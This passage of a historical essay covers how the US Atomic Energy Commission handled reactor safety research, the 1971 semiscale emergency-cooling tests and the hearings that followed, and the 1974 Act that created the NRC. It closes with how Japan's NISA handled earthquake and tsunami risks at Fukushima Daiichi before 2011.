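One cause was a shortage of money, as the Vietnam War and new social programmes strained the federal budget. The Bureau of the Budget asked why spending on safety research should keep growing when the AEC was licensing reactors it had judged safe. The AEC replied that construction permits were not licences to operate and that many safety issues remained open. This was true but awkward, because the AEC had justified early permits by promising that research would answer the remaining questions, and the permits had now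 become an argument for spending less on that research.

Milton Shaw, who ran the development division, also had to pay for safety research on the fast breeder. The commissioners and the Joint Committee both wanted a commercial breeder quickly, and AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg called it "a priority national goal". The committee had a strong hold over the agency because it had to authorise the AEC's budget in detail, as Seaborg (1988) recalled in *Introduction to the Journal of Glenn T. Seaborg*. Shaw cut research on light-water reactors, the ordinary water-cooled kind that American power companies were buying, and increased research on breeder safety. Spending on light-water safety fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Breeder safety received $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in 1970. Even after the cut, Shaw had more to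 spend on light-water safety research than the regulators had for all their work.

The breeder was only partly to blame for LOFT's delay. LOFT's own funding rose gradually. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the project poorly, and the change of purpose in 1967 practically stopped construction for two years. Shaw also insisted on strict quality standards, which Phillips thought wasteful for a reactor meant to undergo a deliberate accident. Walker doubts that tight budgets were the main reason for the delay. He finds that they more clearly affected the supporting experiments, some of which had to stop while the contractor in Idaho laid off researchers. A separate safety agency would also have faced budget cuts and bad contractors, but it would not have had to take money from light-water research to develop a breeder.

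The regulators had little influence over these choices. Both they and the ACRS wanted a study of designs that could survive a meltdown without emergency cooling, but Shaw's division ignored the request. Peter Morris, the director of reactor licensing, complained that he could not always find out what experiments cost or when they would happen. Manufacturers thought much of the programme unnecessary, though they carried out some tests for the AEC. *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era* (Leyse, 2018), a critical account by a nuclear safety consultant, points out that the AEC paid Westinghouse and General Electric to test their own emergency cooling systems.

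### The semiscale tests

While LOFT was under construction, researchers ran smaller experiments to help design it and interpret its results. In November and December 1970 the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, which had taken over the main responsibility from Phillips, ran four "semiscale" tests on a model with a core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. The model contained no nuclear fuel, so researchers heated the core with electricity to imitate decay heat. They then let the cooling water escape and injected emergency coolant. High steam pressure in the vessel kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break as the original water. In February 1971 the company reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

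The design of the model made this result more likely. It had only one loop of pipe carrying water to and from the core, and the break was in that loop. A power reactor had two to four loops, so emergency water might still reach the core through the unbroken ones. The model also differed from a power reactor in scale and in the channels that directed the water. The tests therefore could not show that a real reactor would lose 90 per cent of its emergency coolant.

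But the researchers had not expected the failure, and the AEC was using similar calculations to decide that full-sized systems would work. One scientist on the project felt fairly sure that water would reach a real core but could not quantify the margin of safety. Harold Price, the director of regulation, told the ACRS in March that his staff no longer knew whether it could testify "with reasonable assurance" that the systems in several plants awaiting decisions were adequate.

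Oak Ridge also had worrying results about the metal cladding around the fuel. Manufacturers maintained that the cladding would survive if the core stayed below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but Oak Ridge found that it could turn brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or 35 minutes at 1,950. Brittle cladding can shatter, and if the core then collapses, water cannot flow through it properly.

Price gave the problem to a task force under Stephen Hanauer, his technical adviser. Hanauer soon learned that the contractor had dismantled the semiscale model to build a better one and that there was no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho were about to lose their jobs. Although Hanauer was in charge of the regulators' most urgent technical question, he could not order a repeat of the experiment that had raised it. Congress later gave the new regulator its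 own research office.

### Hurried rules

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet while Hanauer's group worked. It did not tell the Joint Committee, although the law required it to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Two committee members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho, and Seaborg then wrote hastily to the committee's chairman, John Pastore. On 26 May 1971 the *Washington Post* reported the tests on its front page.

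The news came at a bad time for the agency. The Joint Committee was complaining about slow licensing, some regions were short of electricity, and Seaborg was trying to win President Nixon's support for the breeder. Seaborg asked the budget office to restore money for light-water safety research, which he had never done before. He got $2 million, but the AEC official who supervised Shaw thought the programme needed another $30 million or $40 million.

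On 19 June, before Hanauer's task force had finished, the AEC announced interim criteria for emergency cooling. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), it published them on 29 June and they took effect at once. Power companies had to show by calculation that, after a loss of coolant, the cladding would stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit and cool before it became brittle, and that no more than 1 per cent of it would react with water or steam. Because of the semiscale tests, they also had to assume that any emergency coolant injected during the blowdown would not reach the core.

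These rules had some force, since some plants would have to reduce reactor power to meet them, by an estimated 7 or 8 per cent at the two Turkey Point reactors in Florida. Shaw thought them too strict. Walker nevertheless concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons, because it wanted an answer ready before the Joint Committee's hearings opened on 22 June and before nuclear opponents could hold up more licences. Acting quickly was also defensible on safety grounds, since eleven plants were already operating and LOFT was years away. The AEC did itself more harm by first hiding the tests and then presenting the rules as reassurance than it did by hurrying.

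### The emergency cooling hearings

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, attacked the AEC's position in July. It said emergency cooling was likely to fail in an accident and demanded a halt to new operating licences. In a second report that autumn, it argued that the criteria's 2,300-degree limit was too high, that the computer programs were inadequate, and that the AEC had simply assumed the core would keep its shape.

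The first report contained no new experiments, and its prediction of failure went further than the semiscale tests could support. But some of the AEC's experts shared its narrower doubts. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety work at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff did not believe the temperature limit would prevent brittleness under all conditions. Members of Hanauer's task force disagreed about whether the computer programs were reliable. In December 1971 the board considering an operating licence for Indian Point II announced that it lacked enough information to grant one.

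The AEC decided to settle the matter for all plants at once, in public hearings that began in January 1972. Ford (1974), writing from the challengers' side, lists the participants: the regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of 18 power companies, and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups with the Union of Concerned Scientists as its technical arm. AEC employees made up the board that took the evidence. The ACRS told the AEC's new chairman in a letter, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), that it wanted to contribute only through written reports of its members' agreed view. In another letter, *Report on Water Reactor Safety Research* (1972), it repeated that the AEC needed to work more on the computer programs, better emergency cooling and loss-of-coolant accidents.

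The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Walker and Wellock report that they revealed not only the critics' objections but also divisions among the AEC's own experts over the value of the interim criteria. The reactors' defenders also had a serious case. Leeper argued that computer simulations, checked against various experiments, gave assurance that the emergency systems would respond adequately.

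Walker and Wellock describe the changes in the final rule as small but important. The AEC lowered the temperature limit for the cladding from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees. It also limited oxidation, the reaction that makes the metal brittle, to 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point. Both changes partly addressed the critics' concerns, but the AEC did not meet their demand to stop licensing reactors. Walker notes that researchers eventually resolved the outstanding questions about emergency cooling. That supports the regulatory staff's view that the designs were not fundamentally flawed, though the AEC could not have known this in 1971.

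### Gofman and Tamplin on radiation limits

A dispute over the small amounts of radiation that nuclear plants release in normal operation is a less clear example of the AEC avoiding bad news. The AEC allowed a member of the public to receive 0.5 rem (a unit of radiation's biological effect) a year from a plant, and a large population to receive an average of 0.17 rem. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the AEC-funded Lawrence Livermore laboratory, estimated that exposing everyone in the United States to the permitted population average would cause 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year. They later raised the estimate to 32,000. They first wanted the AEC to cut its limits by 90%, then called for plants to release no radioactivity at all.

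Most radiation specialists agreed with the AEC that the real risk was far smaller than Gofman and Tamplin had estimated. The two had extrapolated from high doses to estimate the harm from low ones, and had assumed that the whole country received the permitted dose, which was impossible. To calculate how much a plant could release, the AEC assumed that a person stood outdoors at its boundary all day, every day, and people living farther away would receive much less. In 1968 most plants also released less than 3 per cent of the radioactivity allowed in liquids and less than 1 per cent of that allowed in gases.

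These were good reasons to reject 32,000 cancers as a forecast, but weaker reasons to keep the limits, because plants that released so little could evidently meet much stricter ones. Minnesota had already acted on that reasoning in May 1969, when it told the owner of a plant under construction to keep releases to about 3 per cent of what the AEC allowed. In June 1971 the AEC proposed design objectives that would in effect cut permitted releases about a hundredfold, well beyond the tenfold cut that Gofman and Tamplin had first requested. It wanted extra protection and also hoped to reassure the public and weaken its critics' appeal.

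Industry representatives and radiation specialists protested, and many critics doubted that the AEC would enforce the new objectives. By then the agency's experts struggled to persuade the public even when their evidence was sound. After Victor Bond, a radiation expert at Brookhaven, debated one of the AEC's critics, a college student remarked: "Dr. Bond sounds good, but we can't believe him. He works for the government." Walker and Wellock attribute much of this distrust to the Vietnam War, which had damaged confidence in government, but the AEC had made it worse by the way it handled its own safety research.

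## How Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974

Congress considered giving the AEC's two roles to separate agencies seventeen years before it did so. After the PRDC permit, Senator Anderson ordered the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Study of AEC procedures and organization in licensing of reactor facilities* (1957). In it, the committee's staff advised against a separate regulator because the new agency would struggle to recruit people. That concern was sensible in 1957, when most reactor experts worked for the AEC or its contractors and a new agency would have had only a handful of applications to review, but it was much weaker ten years later, when the regulators had more applications than they could handle.

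In 1961 the AEC separated regulation from development internally by taking the regulatory staff away from the general manager, who had overseen both. In 1963 it moved them to a different location. Two legal scholars, William Berman and Lee Hydeman, had recommended a separate agency. Safety experts advising the AEC preferred to keep the regulators inside the organisation that held most of the technical knowledge, and thought that having a director who reported directly to the commissioners was enough separation.

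After 1961, the official in charge of developing reactors could no longer stop a safety objection from reaching the AEC's five commissioners. But the commissioners still had to weigh that objection against their own development programme, which took up far more of their time. The Senate Committee on Government Operations later observed that the director of regulation exercised nearly all the AEC's regulatory powers because the commissioners were busy with other work. This probably gave the regulators more everyday freedom than their place in the organisation implied, but the commissioners made the final decision in hard cases.

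James Schlesinger, who became chairman in August 1971, tried to change the AEC's attitude without changing the law. That autumn, as Walker and Wellock recount, he told nuclear executives not to expect the AEC to fight their political and commercial battles, and said it should act as a referee. He had already acted on this view by accepting the Calvert Cliffs ruling, which caused delays and cost the industry money. In November the AEC announced organisational changes to strengthen its regulatory programme. But Schlesinger left early in 1973, and nothing obliged his successors to share his view.

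### The conflict of interest and the energy crisis

Criticism of the AEC's double role began almost as soon as the role did. In 1956 John Palfrey, a law professor, wrote that Congress had "tried to have its cake and eat it, too" and that the commissioners would constantly be pulled between conflicting considerations. He became a commissioner in 1962, and three years later he denied that the new Brookhaven accident study existed. *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (Gross 1976), a law journal article sympathetic to the citizens who challenged reactor licences, quotes Palfrey's warning and traces how widely other lawyers came to share it.

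In January 1972 six environmental organisations took the complaint to court. They argued that an agency with a duty to promote nuclear power could not give its opponents a fair hearing, and that the 1954 Act therefore violated the constitutional right to due process. They asked the court to split the AEC and to stop it licensing reactors in the meantime. The court dismissed the case in April 1975 without ruling on the constitutional question, because Congress had abolished the AEC.

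Other judges had doubts about the double role but did not find that it had corrupted particular decisions. In a 1973 case about an operating licence, Judge James Oakes wrote in dissent that the AEC's double role continued to concern him. Two years later, a federal appeals court accepted that a conflict was possible but found no sign in the record that one had "blinded the AEC's judgment". Courts can look only at the record of the case before them, but Congress could change the agency without proving bias in any one licensing decision.

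The White House at first showed little interest in the conflict. In January 1971 President Nixon proposed to merge seven government departments into four, one of them a Department of Natural Resources with an energy division. That department would have taken over policy and funding for the AEC's energy research. The AEC would otherwise have stayed as it was, with both its roles. The Senate committee held hearings but did not send the bill to the full Senate, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

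On 29 June 1973 Nixon proposed a different plan. An Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) would take over the AEC's laboratories and development programmes, along with the Interior Department's research on coal and other fuels. A separate five-member Nuclear Energy Commission would do the licensing. He also announced a five-year, $10 billion programme of energy research. He tied the reorganisation to a revised version of his proposed natural resources department, which was as controversial as the first.

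The energy shortage got much worse after Arab oil producers began an embargo against the United States in October. In a televised speech on 7 November, Nixon asked Congress to create the energy research agency in a separate bill that session. He argued that a country trying to become self-sufficient in energy needed "unified direction of the effort". His officials told the Senate committee that the argument over natural resources might otherwise delay everything.

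The sequence suggests that the energy crisis determined when Congress acted, while the AEC's conflict of interest helped determine where it put the regulators. In 1971, the year of the Calvert Cliffs decision and the emergency cooling dispute, Nixon was willing to leave the AEC's double role alone. He proposed to end it only when he wanted the AEC's laboratories for a larger energy agency. Building that agency out of the AEC meant that reactor licensing needed a new place. The government could have moved the licensing staff into ERDA too, but it probably decided against this because of the long criticism of the AEC.

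The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the file that officials prepared for the president before he signed, supports this order of importance. In it, the budget office listed three purposes: first, bringing energy research together; second, separating promotion from safety, "a reform long sought by many groups"; and third, creating a council to coordinate energy policy. The Senate committee took the conflict between promotion and safety more seriously, describing the separation as a response to growing criticism of the AEC.

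Eric Boyle and Thomas Wellock wrote the official history of the split. In the Department of Energy's announcement of the book (2025), Boyle says that various factors contributed to the AEC's abolition, and that the debates behind the 1974 Act "fundamentally shaped" the country's later search for secure energy.

### Supporters with different aims

Almost nobody defended the combined agency. The AEC asked for the separation in 1973, and its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, testified for the bill. The bill abolished the AEC, but much of its development side would continue in ERDA. The Senate committee expected ERDA to start with 7,107 permanent staff, 5,988 of them from the AEC, along with about 85,000 contractor employees in the AEC's laboratories and factories.

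Representative Chet Holifield sponsored the bill in the House. He had spent years on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, where he chaired the subcommittee on licensing and regulation, and he wanted more reactors built sooner. During the final debate, he complained that applications took eight to ten years and said the country needed to reduce the delays. He saw a separate regulator as compatible with faster licensing. Palfrey, by then back in academic life, saw another benefit for nuclear power's supporters. He wrote in 1974 that the split would help to "defuse the nuclear power critics".

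Environmental groups also wanted the separation, but feared that this version would not change much. Their representatives told the Senate committee that ERDA, full of former AEC employees, would favour nuclear power over other energy sources. They also wanted the new regulator to have enough power to do its job. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists questioned whether Congress was doing more than renaming the AEC's regulatory division.

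The Senate committee agreed with much of this and complained that the first bill would have "simply renamed" the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission while leaving its regulatory division intact. That was a little unfair, because the bill would have moved the development programmes to another agency, which was the main part of the reform. But it would also have made the sitting AEC commissioners the new regulators without a Senate vote, kept a single director in charge of nearly all regulation, and left the regulators dependent on ERDA or outside contractors for research.

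### How the bill changed

On 29 May 1974 the committee voted ten to none for a much stronger version, which named the regulator the Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission. The full Senate debated the bill in August. Negotiators from the two houses then agreed on a final text that kept most of the committee's structure but weakened or removed several of its additions.

| Subject | Bill as introduced, late 1973 | Senate committee's version, June 1974 | Act, October 1974 |
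|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing commissioners | Sitting AEC members continue without a Senate vote | Senate approves every member; party balance and expertise required | Senate approves every member; party balance required, but not expertise |
| Internal organisation | One director of regulation | Three equal directors, with nobody between them and the commissioners | Three directors and an executive director who cannot block their access to the commissioners |
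| Safety research | ERDA staff or outside contractors | The regulator's own research office and staff | The regulator's own research office and staff |
| Defects | No new duty | Officers and employees must report; civil and criminal penalties | Directors and responsible officers must report; civil penalties |
| Abnormal events | No new duty | Quarterly reports to Congress; public notice within 5 days | Quarterly reports to Congress; public notice within 15 days |
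| Help for citizens challenging licences | None | Existing technical reports, and new studies on reasonable request | None |

The sharpest disagreement was over help for the citizens' groups. Senator Lee Metcalf wanted the regulator to give them studies and expert help, and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted it to pay the reasonable costs of groups that needed the money and could contribute something useful. Gross reports an estimate that a serious challenge cost about $100,000, while a power company might budget $500,000 to $1 million. Experts were also hard to find, since nearly all worked for the industry or the AEC.

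The House negotiators insisted on dropping both proposals. They said that Metcalf's proposal would burden the regulator and cause "inordinate delays", and that Congress should wait because the AEC was already considering several requests for payment. Gross answers the complaint about delay by citing a Federal Power Commission survey of 28 plants due to start up in 1973. Across these plants, legal challenges had caused a total of nine months of delay, compared with 84 months for poor labour productivity and 68 for late equipment. The survey is good evidence that opponents were not the main cause of late plants, but it does not show how much more delay they might have caused with public money.

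The Senate's negotiators gave way because they wanted the bill passed before Congress went into recess. Metcalf refused to sign the agreement. The House approved it on 9 October and the Senate the next day. At 5.30 that afternoon, White House officials received a request for comments by 11 the next morning, because President Ford was due to sign the bill at 3.30. In the rush, Congress left the new regulator's earlier name in one section of the Act. That section orders an audit of the Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission, which the rest of the Act calls the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

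### The commissioners and their protection from the president

Congress gave the NRC five commissioners, appointed by the president with the Senate's approval, but did not give it the AEC's responsibility for making reactors succeed. In the Act, Congress declared that separating licensing and regulation from the AEC's other work was in the public interest. Each commissioner has one vote and a right to all the information needed for the job. The president chooses one of the five as chairman and can choose another at any time.

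Commissioners serve five-year terms. Congress gave the first five commissioners terms of one to five years, so that one seat would come up each year and no president could replace everyone at once. According to Mazuzan and Walker, Congress had already given the AEC five members with staggered five-year terms in 1946, because it thought a group would make better decisions about such a far-reaching technology.

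The Act introduced a limit of three NRC commissioners from the same party, though sitting AEC commissioners who moved to the NRC were exempt until their existing terms ended. The old law had let presidents favour their own party, although President Truman, a Democrat, had chosen four Republicans and an independent as the first AEC commissioners. At the time of the Act, all five AEC commissioners were Republicans. The new limit did little to curb enthusiasm for nuclear power, which had strong supporters in both parties.

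The Senate committee had also wanted the commissioners to include experts in reactor safety, health science and environmental science. The House negotiators removed this requirement, saying that expertise still mattered but that Congress should not restrict the president's choice. The Act forbids commissioners to hold any other job while in office, but it does not prevent the president from appointing someone who has spent a career building reactors.

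A president may remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Such wording is usually read to bar a president from dismissing a commissioner merely for unwelcome decisions. The protection depends on presidents respecting it or courts enforcing it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*, no president dismissed a sitting commissioner until June 2025.

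### Three offices and a research budget

The Act divides the NRC's main work among three offices. Nuclear Reactor Regulation licenses reactors and reviews their safety. Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards covers the handling, transport and protection of nuclear materials. Nuclear Regulatory Research carries out or pays for the studies the regulators need. The commissioners appoint each office's director and can dismiss them.

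The materials office grew out of concern about plutonium theft, which had little to do with promotion. The industry expected to begin using large amounts of plutonium as reactor fuel, and the AEC conceded that skilled terrorists might make a bomb from 44 pounds of it. An internal AEC study called the existing protection against theft "entirely inadequate", partly because the regulators gave it less attention than reactor safety. A regulator can neglect one duty for another in this way even if it has no promotional duties. The Senate committee responded by giving protection against theft its own director.

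The committee also wanted no official between the directors and the commissioners. It reasoned that commissioners who no longer had weapons and reactor programmes to run could supervise the regulators themselves. In the final Act, Congress restored a senior manager, the executive director for operations, but forbade that person to limit the directors' right to go straight to the commissioners, so a director can legally report bad news about a reactor to them even if the manager is reluctant.

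The research office fixed a problem Stephen Hanauer had faced in 1971, when he could not order the semiscale tests repeated. By 1974 the AEC had separated safety research on ordinary reactors from breeder development, but the new safety research office was still on the general manager's side of the agency. The Act let the NRC decide what research it needed and pay for it. It also required ERDA to provide the research services the NRC requested, at the NRC's expense, and to give the NRC access to information and facilities.

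This let the NRC choose its own research questions, but it still depended on others to answer them, because the national laboratories went to ERDA and building duplicates would have been extremely expensive. The Act also describes the research staff transferred to the NRC as people needed for "confirmatory assessment", which means checking safety claims rather than designing better reactors. Even so, the Senate committee expected the regulator's operating budget to more than double, from $54.4 million to $125.4 million in fiscal 1975, with $53 million of the new total going to safety research.

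### Regulating the government's own reactors

The AEC had not needed an outside licence for its own experimental reactors. Under the Act, ERDA needed a licence from the NRC for a new demonstration reactor if it supplied a power company's network or was used to show that a design was commercially suitable. ERDA also needed licences for demonstration fast breeders and certain stores for highly radioactive waste. The first bill had covered future demonstration reactors on a power company's system and future disposal sites for highly radioactive commercial waste. The Senate committee pushed for broader coverage so that regulators would learn about a new technology before companies applied for licences to use it.

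This may have been the Act's most direct answer to the conflict of interest. In the PRDC case, the AEC had judged the safety of a private reactor that it was helping to pay for. Now ERDA would spend public money on a breeder, and a separate commission would decide whether it was safe enough to run. But Congress left ERDA responsible for the safety of its weapons plants and purely experimental reactors, so the government still regulated itself where there was no commercial purpose.

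### Duties to report trouble

The Act requires directors and responsible officers of nuclear companies and their suppliers to tell the NRC immediately if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. They must also report breaches of rules related to such hazards. An officer who knowingly and consciously fails to report can be fined. The Senate committee's version had also covered ordinary employees and included criminal penalties, but Congress narrowed it. The final duty covers component manufacturers, who might learn of a fault affecting many plants before any one plant's owner does.

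The NRC must also give Congress a quarterly list of "abnormal occurrences", meaning unplanned events that it considers significant for public health or safety, with their causes and any action taken to prevent a repeat. It must publish the basic facts as widely as reasonably possible within 15 days of learning of an event. These rules would have made it harder for officials to justify the kind of silence that followed the semiscale tests, though a disappointing experiment might not have counted because it is not an event at a licensed plant. Courts can review the NRC's decisions about which events are significant.

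Congress also gave the NRC a task that fits less well with a purely regulatory role. The NRC had to survey the country for possible "nuclear energy centers", large sites that could hold many reactors or fuel plants, and it could adopt policies encouraging companies to build there. The safety argument was that fewer sites might be easier to guard and to keep away from cities. But the survey also had to estimate future demand for electricity, and it came close to the planning for growth that Congress was taking away from the AEC's regulators.

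### What the NRC inherited

The AEC ceased to exist on 19 January 1975. About 1,970 of its employees, almost a quarter of the staff, joined the NRC, and 6,320 joined ERDA. The White House estimated that ERDA would have $4,193 million for fiscal 1975 and the NRC about $140 million, roughly a thirtieth as much. Much of ERDA's budget was for weapons and basic science, but the government planned to spend $473 million that year on developing the fast breeder reactor, more than three times the NRC's budget.

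Congress was preparing the NRC to regulate a much larger industry than the one that developed. The Senate committee's projections showed the number of reactors growing from 43 to 1,000 by 2000, when they would produce 60 per cent of the country's electricity. To regulate that growth, the NRC needed experienced staff at once, and the only large group available was the AEC's. By 1974, Congress could avoid the recruiting problem of 1957 by transferring a complete regulatory staff instead of hiring one.

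The Act kept all the AEC's rules, permits and licences in force until somebody changed them, including the emergency cooling rule that had come out of the long hearings. Cases already under way continued as if the Act had not passed. The reactor later damaged at Three Mile Island, for example, had a construction permit from the AEC and an operating licence from the NRC.

Starting again would have been hard to defend, because companies had spent billions of dollars under the AEC's permits, and operating plants would have had no valid rules to follow while the NRC wrote new ones. But continuity also made the NRC responsible for dozens of designs that it had not approved and could not cheaply change. Gross points out that the NRC also kept the AEC's habit of settling most questions with the applicant before the public hearing, by which time the staff had usually decided to support the licence.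 Even so, she calls the separation a worthwhile first step.

The NRC's first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner since 1973 and, by Gross's account, had played a major part in promoting plutonium-fuelled reactors. For several years, then, any difference between the AEC's decisions and the NRC's reflects the same people doing much the same work under different instructions. That makes the change in instructions easier to study, but it is also a reason to expect its effects to appear gradually.

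ERDA lasted less than three years. Congress had asked the president to report by June 1975 on whether to create a single energy department, and in October 1977 ERDA and two other agencies were merged into the Department of Energy. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) notes that the new department was the first to hold most of the federal government's energy programmes. A cabinet secretary was now responsible for promoting nuclear power, while the NRC remained outside the department. The department and the NRC both survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s, as Wellock and Boyle recount.

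## How Japan's regulator weakened safety rules before Fukushima

Three years after the United States split the AEC, Japan moved the licensing of commercial reactors into the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NISA took over that work in 2001, and over the next ten years its officials learned of several dangers to Japan's older reactors. They usually let the power companies decide what to do about these dangers and when.

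Most of the evidence comes from two official inquiries. Parliament's commission, NAIIC, had the power to demand documents and published its conclusions in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). The cabinet appointed a separate Investigation Committee, which published its early findings in *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date* (2011). NAIIC concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, while the Investigation Committee put more weight on ordinary failings such as overwork and a lack of expertise. Capture explains some episodes well, but others look more like the failures of a small and badly prepared agency.

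### Why new rules threatened old plants

Japan had no backfitting law, which would have required existing plants to meet new safety rules. NISA could tell a company to compare an old plant with a new guideline, but it had no legal power to make the company fix what it found. *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018) points out that owners of old plants could therefore avoid updating them even as international standards rose. Kiyoshi Kurokawa chaired NAIIC, so the article restates the commission's view rather than independently confirming it.

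Past lawsuits made officials reluctant to ask for a law requiring precautions against severe accidents. Opponents of nuclear power had sued to have reactor permits withdrawn, and the government had defended the permits by arguing that its existing rules made reactors safe enough. According to the Investigation Committee, officials worried that making the precautions compulsory would imply that the old rules had been inadequate.

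TEPCO shared this worry and also had money at stake. NAIIC found that TEPCO opposed new rules because they might weaken its position in court and interrupt its reactors' operation. It lobbied against them through the industry association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. When TEPCO's managers met to review the risks to their nuclear business, they listed a loss of public trust and lower operating rates, but never a severe accident. TEPCO explained that its plant department dealt with safety separately. If so, the managers who considered the cost of a shutdown were not comparing it with the cost of a meltdown.

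Officials had also made promises to the towns around the plants. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* (2012), part of the Investigation Committee's final report, quotes Nobuaki Terasaka, who led NISA at the time of the accident. He said that if people asked whether a plant was safe, NISA replied that of course it was. When officials tried to talk about the remaining risks, even supporters of nuclear power asked why they had left problems unsolved. Atsuyuki Suzuki, a former chairman of the NSC, said that winning local approval for a reactor took at least ten years. If designers adopted newer technology in the meantime, the company might have to change its explanation to residents.

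A regulator outside METI would have faced some of this pressure, because it too would have had old permits to defend. But METI's minister was also responsible for the electricity supply, which gave him another reason to avoid finding fault with old plants.

### The earthquake re-check

TEPCO began building Fukushima Daiichi in 1967, in an area that engineers thought had very little seismic activity. They designed the first reactors for a maximum ground acceleration of 265 gal, a little over a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. NAIIC called this figure remarkably low.

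The NSC issued earthquake guidelines in 1981 and revised them in September 2006 after five years' work. NISA then told the companies to check their existing plants against the revised guidelines. In March 2008 TEPCO submitted an interim report on unit 5 that assumed shaking of up to 600 gal and concluded that the reactor was safe. NISA accepted the report in 2009, although TEPCO had assessed only the reactor building and seven of the many other structures and systems important to safety. TEPCO submitted similarly limited reports on the other five units in June 2009.

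The complete check was due the same month. TEPCO decided on its own to postpone it until January 2016, and NISA let it do so. TEPCO knew from the interim work that the plant needed many reinforcements, but by March 2011 it had added none to units 1, 2 and 3, which later melted down. NAIIC described NISA's attitude as tacit consent. After the accident, TEPCO and NISA confirmed that some important pipes and supports in unit 5, a newer reactor, had also failed to meet the standard.

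In July 2007 an earthquake started a fire at another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and the Investigation Committee found that dealing with problems there took up much of NISA's time. This partly excuses NISA's slowness but hardly justifies a delay of six and a half years, especially as NISA knew that the Fukushima plant needed reinforcement. The delay also affected tsunami protection, which the NSC's 2006 guidelines covered. NISA concentrated on earthquake resistance, made only limited checks of tsunami defences, and waited for the companies to report.

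### The tsunami estimates

The main buildings of units 1 to 4 stood about 10 metres above sea level, and the seawater pumps stood at about 4 metres. A wave only slightly higher than TEPCO expected could therefore disable the pumps, and one higher than 10 metres could flood the buildings that housed the generators and electrical equipment.

| Date | Height considered | Basis | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
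| Before 2002 | 3.1 m | TEPCO's earlier assumption | TEPCO and the regulators |
| February 2002 | 5.7 m | Civil engineers' method, using recorded tsunamis | TEPCO and NISA |
| August 2006 | 14 m | Study of what such a wave would do, not of how likely it was | NISA and several power companies |
| 2008 | 15.7 m | Source of an 1896 tsunami, moved south to the sea off Fukushima | TEPCO; NISA from 7 March 2011 |
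| 2008 | More than 9 m | New research on the Jogan tsunami of the year 869 | TEPCO; NISA from 7 March 2011 |

The 5.7-metre figure came from a method that a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers developed, partly from the power companies' research. The committee used only tsunamis with reliable records, which went back 300 or 400 years, so the method could easily miss a wave that came once in a thousand years. NAIIC found that the companies had been improperly involved in choosing the method and that NISA adopted it without examining whether it was valid.

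In July 2002 the government's earthquake research headquarters warned that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, a deep trough in the seabed off the east coast. This included the sea off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. Seismologists disagreed about the warning, and in 2006 the government's disaster council left such an earthquake out of its plans for lack of scientific evidence. Specialists generally did not expect a magnitude 9 earthquake there. TEPCO and NISA were therefore not ignoring a settled scientific view.

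After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, and several power companies held a study session on the danger from tsunamis. The participants recognised that a 14-metre wave could flood the turbine buildings and disable the power equipment, according to an August 2006 paper quoted in the Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in ’06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012).

In 2008, TEPCO made its own calculations to test the research headquarters' warning. That October, it asked the civil engineers' society to study the question, and Ichiro Takekuro, then an executive vice president, received results afterwards, according to the Japanese news report *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008* (2011). According to another report, *TEPCO procrastinated even after tsunami threat shown*, managers discussed waterproofing buildings and pumps but kept the official tsunami estimate at 5.7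 metres.

In its defence, TEPCO said it had no good evidence for placing the 1896 earthquake off Fukushima. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a spokesman called the predictions a trial based on severe assumptions and denied that NISA had told the company to prepare for larger waves. This uncertainty was a fair reason to doubt that 15.7 metres was a forecast, but a weaker reason to do nothing for more than two years, since a generator room can be waterproofed without knowing exactly where an earthquake will start.

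TEPCO's own estimate of the tsunami risk should also have worried the company. It put the yearly chance of a tsunami higher than the plant was designed to withstand at about one in 10,000, and concluded that the risk to the reactor core was not high. But existing studies, which covered only causes inside the plant, put the chance of core damage at about one in a million per reactor per year. On those figures, if a tenth of such tsunamis damaged a core, tsunamis would have been ten times as likely to do so as all the internal causes together.

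NISA had another warning in June 2009, when Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government institute, asked a panel on nuclear regulation why it had not considered the Jogan tsunami. He said "I find it unacceptable" (Lincoln Daily News, 2012). TEPCO did not show NISA its 2008 results until a meeting on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident. Its briefing paper, which AP (2012) later obtained, was stamped "handle with care". Kobayashi, the NISA official who had called the meeting after hearing about the Jogan research, remembered a polite and perfunctory discussion of 30 or 40 minutes.

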